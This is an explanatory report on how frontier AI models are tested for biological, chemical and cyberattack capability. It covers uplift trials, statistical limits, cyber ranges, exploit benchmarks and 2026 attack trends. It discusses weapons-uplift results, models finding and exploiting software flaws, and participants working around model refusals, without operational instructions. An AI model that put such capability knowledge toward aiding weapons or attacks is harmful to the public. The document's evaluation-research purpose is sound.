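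A new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%, a jump that no ordinary safety margin would have covered. Safety margins therefore work only when combined with repeated testing that uses methods at least as good as those attackers have. They also offer little protection against a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

A low score is the weakest evidence of safety when the attacker is a hostile state or the model's weights are public or stolen. A state may have specialists and money that evaluators can't match, and its abilities are secret. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model much as the evaluators did, and can keep trying long after the tests have ended. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore needs a much wider safety margin than one that keeps its model on its own servers.

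## Tests for biological and chemical weapons risk

Frontier models now beat specialists on several written tests of biology. Whether this knowledge would help an untrained person make a weapon is much less certain. Testers estimate this with five kinds of test, listed here roughly from least to most realistic and expensive: questions about facts, questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, sessions in which experts probe a model, trials in which people write plans, and trials in which people do harmless work in a real laboratory.

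### Written questions

Multiple-choice questions take little work to mark because a computer can do it. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies. Automatically marked questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

The easiest of these tests check what a model knows. Ho and Berg think that many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark resemble a science quiz. LAB-Bench is closer to research work, but in one part models have to spot errors that the test's writers planted in published laboratory instructions, and a real attacker could look up the correct version.

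SecureBio, an independent organisation that assesses AI models for biological risk, designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure troubleshooting in a virology laboratory. The questions often include a picture, and many depend on tacit knowledge of laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, partly because they must identify every true statement in a list. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading reasoning model in the test's original study outscored 94% of the experts.

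Anthropic reported in March 2025 that Claude had gone from below the expert baseline on this test to comfortably above it within a year. Claude also beat experts at planning how to copy and combine DNA, but was still worse at interpreting scientific figures. Scores have kept rising. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 57.4% on the virology test, compared with 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

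Ho and Berg call a high score on such tests "highly ambiguous". One reason is that the expert who wrote each question had already picked out the details that mattered and described them in the right terms. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know what to tell the model.

### Expert red teaming

Specialists who question a model at length can ask follow-up questions and recognise a plausible answer that would fail in practice, which a fixed set of questions can't do. However, the results depend on the opinions of a few people, who may disagree. When Anthropic consulted biodefence experts in early 2025, some saw improvement in the model's knowledge of certain aspects of weapons work, while others thought its plans contained too many critical failures for an attack to succeed.

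Experts ask better questions than novices and catch more of a model's mistakes, so their sessions with it can overstate how much it would help a beginner. These sessions are better suited to judging whether the model could help a trained team.

### OpenAI's trial of 2024

Neither method shows how well people would have done without the model. OpenAI designed its January 2024 study to measure this. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, it randomly assigned half the participants to use only the internet and half to use GPT-4 as well. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI might differ in skill from those who don't.

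Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to an attack. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that no participant would learn a complete path to a weapon. Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours. Experts marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

On a ten-point scale, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 than for experts without it, and 0.25 points higher for students with it than for students without it. Mean completeness scores were also higher with GPT-4, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though this may be partly because a language model writes down details that a person would leave out. None of these differences was statistically significant, and using the model didn't save time.

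The gap between experts and students is hard to interpret because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a helpful-only model, while the students had the standard one and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The students' smaller gain may therefore reflect safeguards as much as GPT-4's ability to help beginners.

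An average can also hide the results that matter most. If the model raises many people's scores from 2 to 3, they will all still fail, but if it raises a few from 6 to 8, those few may be close to a workable answer. OpenAI therefore also counted how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10, its chosen threshold for increased concern. On almost every task, more people reached that threshold with GPT-4 than without it, but again the differences were not significant.

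The threshold of 8 was a judgement call. Only a score of 10 meant that someone had completed the task, but very few people scored 9 or 10 on most tasks, so a higher threshold would have shown little. A threshold of 7 gave a similar pattern.

### Why "not significant" does not mean safe

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, usually less than 5% of the time. Small trials seldom meet this standard even when the effect is real. Suppose that 2 of 25 people reach the level of concern without a model and 6 of 25 reach it with one. Although the number tripled, a common statistical test shows that chance alone would produce an increase at least that large about 12% of the time. The result is therefore not significant, and a company that treated "not significant" as "safe" would release the model.

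OpenAI made the standard even stricter because it was making many comparisons. If researchers make twenty comparisons at the 5% level, they should expect about one false alarm even if the model has no effect. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so with twenty comparisons each result would have to meet a standard of 0.25%. OpenAI notes that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy. Picking that measure after seeing the data would have been bad practice, but if OpenAI had named it as the main measure beforehand, the same data would have triggered a warning.

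The usual rules for statistical significance exist mainly to prevent false alarms. OpenAI points out that for a test meant to give warning, missing a danger may be far worse than a false alarm. A larger trial would help, but it would be expensive. It would also expose more people to dangerous information, so OpenAI limited the number of participants.

RAND, an American research organisation, published a study at about the same time as OpenAI's. RAND's participants worked in teams and for much longer than OpenAI's. RAND concluded that language models did not yet increase access to information about biological attacks. OpenAI did see signs of a benefit, and thought this might be because it used a helpful-only model, a larger sample, and different tasks and scoring.

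Neither study found a significant effect, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. *Bioweapons*, a summary of research on the subject, calls RAND's result the strongest evidence against immediate concern. The result was reasonable evidence that the chatbots of the time did not make planning dramatically easier. But RAND's study had fewer participants than OpenAI's, so it was even less able to rule out a moderate effect. The models it tested are also now several generations old.

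### Written plans improve

Later trials of written planning have found larger effects. In early 2025, Anthropic ran small experiments with employees and outside participants, and those with access to Claude seemed to write better plans than those with only the internet. But the highest-scoring plan from someone using the model still contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world.

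Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes further trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan, which biodefence experts then marked. Some participants could use Claude without its safeguards. Those with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors than those with only the internet. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger protections as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model could seriously help people with basic scientific training.

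Participants in a virology planning trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*. That is a large improvement, though any one of those failures could still ruin a plan. The best plan in each group matters at least as much as the average, because an attacker needs only one good plan.

Outsiders have trouble judging how alarming such results are. Ho and Berg found that Anthropic's Opus 4 trial had set a fivefold improvement over the internet group as the threshold for significant added risk. The internet group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would require a score of 125%. That may make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but the system card did not give the range of possible scores, even though publishing it would do little to help anyone make a weapon.

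Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Scale AI and SecureBio, ran a broader study with 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems, all on paper or on a computer. Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison probably favors the novices. Safeguards seem to have made little difference, since 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

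AI did not help participants on one long virology task. They had all received the key scientific paper, so they did not have to search for it, and the researchers suspect that searching is where AI would have helped most. If they are right, some of the uplift in other written trials may come from faster and better searching.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. Some participants evidently failed to get good answers that the models could have given, or got them and didn't trust them. A trial with people therefore measures both their skill at using AI and the AI's abilities, so scores could rise as the public gets more practice, even if the models stay the same.

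### Trials in real laboratories

In the most realistic tests, people work in a laboratory with harmless materials, on tasks that require some of the same skills as dangerous work. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people performed basic procedures. Anthropic found no uplift from Claude, but the participants without Claude did surprisingly well, which left little room for the model to help.

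The US Department of Energy's Los Alamos National Laboratory ran another pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-day task that involved getting harmless bacteria to make a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. In groups that small, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. An expert helped participants who got stuck.

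The pilot was more useful as a lesson in design. An earlier version used a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak, in line with OpenAI's original plan to test GPT-4o. Volunteers found the video and audio distracting, and the model's instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that hardly anyone can finish without AI, because otherwise the trial can't show uplift. They also recommend dividing the task into independent segments so that people who fail one can still attempt the next. They doubt that such trials will ever be large enough for conventional statistics, and would rather record in detail how AI helps or misleads people.

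A much larger trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

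The five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers chose their main measure in advance, which was whether a person completed all three central tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%).

AI showed some signs of helping below that level. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a pooled analysis of the tasks that they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial benefit.

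Even this trial was too small to answer its main question. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help.

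### Why high scores have not led to success in the laboratory

AI's effect varied across the trials that report a score or success rate for both groups. The figures for Zhang and colleagues are average scores, and the others are the share of people who succeeded.

| Work attempted by novices | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on human pathogens (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 41.3% |
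| Virology troubleshooting questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Long virology task with the key paper supplied (Zhang and colleagues) | 58.2% | 53.4% |
| Three-day laboratory task, first attempt (Romero-Severson and colleagues) | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Growing human cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three central laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

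A common explanation for the weaker laboratory results is that text can't teach manual skill. The Cambridge trial gives this some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading a description.

But manual skill can't be the whole explanation. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and the ability to tell whether the cells are healthy, but more than half of the people without AI managed it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on the experience of SecureBio's scientists in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They think biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience as a defence.

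Bad advice from the models also caused failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the Cambridge participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA task, in which people first had to choose the right materials and method, a step they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis found that 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 had completed the task, which suggested that the rest had failed during the lab work.

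According to their notebooks, many participants had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). The higher figure may overstate how well the others would have done with better advice, because the people who chose correctly may have been more capable in general. Practical difficulties were also still a large obstacle, since 17 of the 29 failed despite having a workable approach.

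How participants used AI may also have contributed. They had only four hours of training with language models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photo, although one might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have been enough.

Better models can remove some of these obstacles. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. The 2025 result therefore offers little reassurance about current models. Beginners might still fail, however, because better advice might only get more of them to the steps that require practice. A new trial with current models would be the best way to find out.

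The organisers of all these trials also supplied the laboratory and the materials. In the Cambridge trial, participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. A real attempt would be harder in those respects, though an attacker might have more than eight weeks and stronger motivation.

Experts appear to take the written tests seriously. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

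Forecasts of this kind deserve some caution. Before the Cambridge results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. They overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help.

### The newest models

Developers have largely stopped trying to show that their best models are below the threshold for known weapons. OpenAI, for example, rates the whole GPT-5.6 family High. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. This judgement is cautious, given the mixed laboratory results, but the written trials make it hard to argue that the model could not provide such help.

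It is harder to judge whether models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, released earlier in 2026, had not reached this threshold, but called the judgement "much less clear" than for previous models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was also below the threshold.

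Trials with novices reveal little about whether a model could help someone develop a new weapon, because the people who might do so would already have scientific training. Tests have to measure the quality of the model's ideas and scientific judgement. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes one harmless way to do this. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to have GPT-5 propose improvements to a standard laboratory method over several rounds of real experiments. Such a test shows whether a model can learn from results, though improving a known method is much easier than inventing a weapon.

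*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably does not meet the novel-weapons threshold but criticises the evidence. Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on human judgement, and the reviewers think fewer than ten experts may have been involved. In one automated test of biological design, the model had a budget of a million tokens, or about $50. The reviewers estimate that the human experts in the comparison had two to ten times the resources. A larger budget might have raised the model's score.

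The reviewers are most concerned that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities before release, although it had arranged one for other risks. SecureBio examined GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it, which shows that such assessments are possible at short notice. Anthropic's finding may well be right, but a second opinion is especially valuable when a company describes its own judgement as uncertain.

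There is even less evidence on chemical weapons. The human trials by OpenAI, Scale AI, Los Alamos and the Cambridge researchers all concerned biology. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark has 408 questions on chemistry and 1,273 on biology. Only three experts gave feedback on how much Mythos 5.1 could help with chemical weapons. OpenAI uses biological tests as an indicator for both kinds of weapon, but there are few results against which to check this practice.

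## Tests for cyberattack capability

Cyberattack tests have given clearer results than biology tests because testers can give a model a computer and a target and watch what it does. In biology, they have to estimate how much a model's advice would help someone in a laboratory. In early 2025, the models that Anthropic tested could not attack a simulated company network without help. By the end of 2026, two OpenAI models could take over a better-protected simulated network in every run they finished.

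### Puzzles, cyber ranges and real software

Early cyber tests of AI models relied on capture-the-flag puzzles, which are cheap to run and easy to mark, since the model either finds the hidden text or doesn't. AISI sorts its puzzles into four difficulty levels, from those suited to a technical person with no security training to those that need an expert.

A puzzle usually tests one skill on one system. A real attack on a company can involve dozens of steps across many machines and take a skilled team days or weeks. To test whether a model can carry out such an attack, evaluators build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the institute first adapted public puzzles but found that they were too simple and unrealistic, and that they provided little evidence about attacks on networks monitored by defenders.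 A range can include several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive software, and a model has to plan over a long period to get through it.

Evaluators also have models search real software for flaws that nobody has reported. Security specialists call these zero-days because the software's makers have had no days to fix them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, so finding one is good evidence of skill. Finding a flaw also allows the software's maker to fix it.

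Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. The attacker also needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner has not allowed. The abilities to find flaws and to exploit them can develop at different speeds. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but this gap was reassuring for only about a month.

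Some searches look for configuration mistakes rather than software flaws. AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for such mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform. The models helped staff find and fix several real problems. The exercise was closer to an ordinary company's situation than any puzzle is, but it is less informative about an attacker's chances because AISI's own engineers and security staff were working with the models.

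### From 50 machines to Zero Energy

In March 2025, Anthropic described experiments with Carnegie Mellon University on simulated networks of about 50 machines. A model had to study the network, find and exploit vulnerable software, and move from one machine to another. None of the models could do this unaided. When researchers gave them software tools built for the task, Claude and other models replicated an attack similar to a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency.

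The tools handled some of the planning as well as the technical detail, so the result was a good measure of what a competent group could already do with the models, but not a fair measure of the models alone. Anthropic expected better models to make such tools unnecessary, and said the ranges would let it give warning when that happened. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude often finished in the top quarter of hacking contests designed for people, though it trailed the best human teams on the hardest challenges.

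AISI's first widely reported range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from studying the target to taking over the whole network. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish the range. It completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

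Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on the computers that run industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading much into the failure. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test showed almost nothing about its ability to attack industrial systems.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large nearly a fifth of the time. But the first success on Cooling Tower came from an update to an existing model, so a company that tested only when it released a new model would have missed it.

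AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest of them. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in, so a model has to find weaknesses that arose by accident, as most do in real networks.

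| Range | Model | Reported | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 machines | Claude and others | March 2025 | None without special tools |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
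| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports.

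Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which limit what the public version will do, were off, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9 also reports that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The result therefore does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into any given company. But these conditions explain much less of the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only that summer, failed every attempt.

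That jump is the most worrying part of the result for early warning. AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). A tester who counted only complete solutions would have seen no successes from one model and then success on every attempt by the next. Partial credit, such as AISI's count of steps completed on The Last Ones, might have shown a rise earlier.

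### What Claude Mythos Preview did to real software

In Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues report that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

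Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, a developer can't expect to avoid a dangerous cyber capability by choosing not to teach it.

Anthropic's best-known comparison of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview uses flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in one version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. Mozilla had fixed them all in the next version. Anthropic asked each model to turn the flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded in 29 more cases.

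The news aggregator Feedbagel reported the result as a percentage in its headline *Anthropic's Mythos AI Achieves 72.4% Success Rate in Generating Browser Sandbox Exploits*. That figure fits Anthropic's count if there were 250 attempts, and two successes in several hundred attempts is under 1%. But the word "sandbox" is misleading. A sandbox stops malicious code in one part of a program from reaching the rest of the computer, and Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that their test target had no process sandbox and lacked the browser's other extra protections. The 72% is the rate at which the model got through one layer of a browser using flaws that had already been found, not the chance of taking over a Firefox user's computer. Mythos Preview did break through all the layers of a browser in at least one other case, but Anthropic gives no success rate for that.

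Anthropic ran a broader test on about a thousand open-source projects. It ran each model once at each of roughly 7,000 points where data enters those programs, then graded the worst failure the model caused from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached grade 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten separate programs, all fully up to date. That is a low rate for 7,000 runs, but an attacker may need only one such failure.

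Outsiders could check very little of this at the time. More than 99% of the flaws had not been fixed, and publishing them would have helped attackers. For each flaw it discussed but could not describe, Anthropic published a cryptographic fingerprint, which will let it prove later that it already had the details. It also hired security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%.

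Anthropic suggests that it has found over a thousand more flaws of critical severity, if reviewers continue to agree with the severity ratings. That is plausible but not certain. Anthropic sends the reports rated most severe to its reviewers first, so their agreement about those reports might not carry over to the thousands that nobody has examined.

The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic had to pay for a thousand runs, at a total of just under $20,000, because nobody could know in advance which would succeed. On Zero Energy, every run by GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, so an attacker would not have to pay for hundreds of failures. The $50 quoted for Zero Energy is for the fastest run, however, and is probably below the average.

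### Why older tests stopped being useful

According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview solved every Cybench puzzle on the first attempt. About a year earlier, the company's best model had solved a third of them. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Carlini and colleagues say they turned to previously unknown flaws partly because Mythos Preview had mostly saturated the benchmarks Anthropic had been using. They were also concerned about data contamination, because in a few tests on known flaws the model referred to published explanations of how to exploit them.

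Searching for unknown flaws avoids both problems, but it makes a poor yardstick. Once a flaw is found and fixed, the next model can't find it again, so two models never face quite the same test. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, accept that such searches show what a model can do without measuring it precisely. They describe three harder benchmarks:

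- ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser. It divides the work of building an exploit into 16 separate abilities, so a model gets credit for partial progress. Mythos Preview reached the top grade, the ability to run any code it liked within the engine, on 21 of the flaws. The only other model to reach it at all did so on two, with the help of special software.
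- ExploitGym has 898 known flaws in widely used software. With two hours for each and some of the usual protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 through the intended flaw, or about 17%. Opus 4.6 managed 15. If successes through other flaws also count, the totals rise to 226 and 36.
- SCONE-bench covers smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. In a simulation of 12 contracts that people had attacked in 2026, Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model.

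SCONE-bench is unusual in measuring harm directly, in dollars. But it has only 12 contracts, so one or two valuable ones can determine the result. Mythos Preview led largely because it was the only model to exploit all 12.

At least one of these benchmarks did not stay difficult for long. In September 2026, about four months after Cheng and colleagues described ExploitBench as a harder test, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it. OpenAI also rebuilt the benchmark with flaws from the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym.

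The gap between 100% and 39% could mean that Astra had seen material about the older flaws in training, or that the newer flaws are harder to exploit because browser makers keep adding protections. The two scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. The lower score is more useful for judging danger, because an attacker wants to exploit flaws that people have not had time to fix.

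An outside evaluation found the same unevenness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on individual tasks in attacking networks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. It scored 52% on evading detection, almost unchanged from 51%. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a thoroughly protected target.

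OpenAI defines its Critical threshold partly by what a model can do to "hardened" targets. Evaluators have no common scale for how well protected a target is, so the word can cover very different systems. EconoTimes also calls Zero Energy a hardened network, and GPT-6 Astra solved it on every finished run.

### Timing tasks by human experts

AISI also tracks progress with the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete reliably, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, was 16 minutes.

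A measure in hours is easier to interpret than a score on a particular set of puzzles, and it can keep rising as testers add longer tasks. In February 2026, AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, down from 8 months the previous November. Leaving out any one model kept the new estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results from a similar measurement of software tasks implied 4.2 months, so the pace was probably not specific to AISI's puzzles.

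The estimates still depend on rough inputs. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. How long a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty for models, which fail at some short tasks and easily complete some long ones.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, but AISI could not tell how much better. Its longest puzzle takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on computing time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth too once AISI removed the limit. AISI had kept the limit partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon.

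Measuring tasks in human hours therefore stops being informative, as any other test does, unless someone keeps writing longer tasks, and checking those against real people is slow and expensive. The Last Ones, a range estimated to take 20 hours, is longer than any of the puzzles. But AISI left its ranges out of the calculation because it had only two at the time, too few to plot a trend.

### What attackers did in 2026

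For most of the year, the capability shown in tests far exceeded any visible harm. By September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but as of 3 November experts had not yet seen the number of flaws attackers exploit rise to match the number being found, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

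Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers had combined software built for authorised security testing with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. Compared with people working without such tools, these systems were faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failure immediately and cost little to run. The FBI said both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using them.

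The NCSC stressed that the attacks were ordinary. None of the weaknesses was new, and the tools didn't let attackers do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Defenders could also detect the attacks easily, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

The November reports are compatible, since AI-assisted attacks could have multiplied while remaining a small share of all attacks. Martin gives no count of the attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear. Defenders are also most likely to notice and report noisy attacks, so AI-assisted attacks could look clumsier overall than they are.

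### Whether the tests gave notice

Most of the tests that made news in 2026 measured whether a model could do something that only a skilled professional could do before. The harm that the NCSC described came from doing familiar things more often. A warning level based on advanced skill could miss this harm entirely, because a cheap model that exploits old weaknesses in thousands of organisations may never come near that level.

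Some of the tests did address speed and scale. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) covers N-days, flaws that software makers have disclosed and fixed but that many users have not yet patched. These flaws cause much real damage, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview could crash the system with 18 of 21 recently fixed flaws in Windows, and that it demonstrated the first crash within 31 minutes. It also built eight full exploits, the slowest of which took 5.7 hours. An organisation that waits a month to install updates would be exposed for most of that month. Anthropic published the study in June, about three months before the NCSC's rise began.

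The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, but it is still a reasonable stand-in for the networks of poorly protected organisations. AISI listed the missing defences as limitations and concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. According to the NCSC, attackers have been reaching organisations that neglect basic security. Martin reports that when strong models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer, most got in by basic means, such as login details left exposed.

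The tests were less useful for predicting who would cause the harm. Anthropic and AISI tested the most capable models, under conditions that few attackers could match. Their results could show which capabilities would eventually become cheap. Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available between late 2026 and mid-2027, but attackers did not need to wait for them. The rise in attacks began in September, and the NCSC attributed it largely to widely available hacking tools used with cheap models.

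The most accurate public warning about the kind of harm came from a forecast rather than a test. In an assessment covering the two years to 2027, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and so increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest fixes. According to ISMS.online's summary, it expected greater "volume and impact" but not novel attacks. The forecast relied on knowledge of how attackers work, which puzzle scores cannot provide. The NCSC did not predict the month when attacks would rise, though, and the tests showed the underlying ability growing faster than analysts had assumed.

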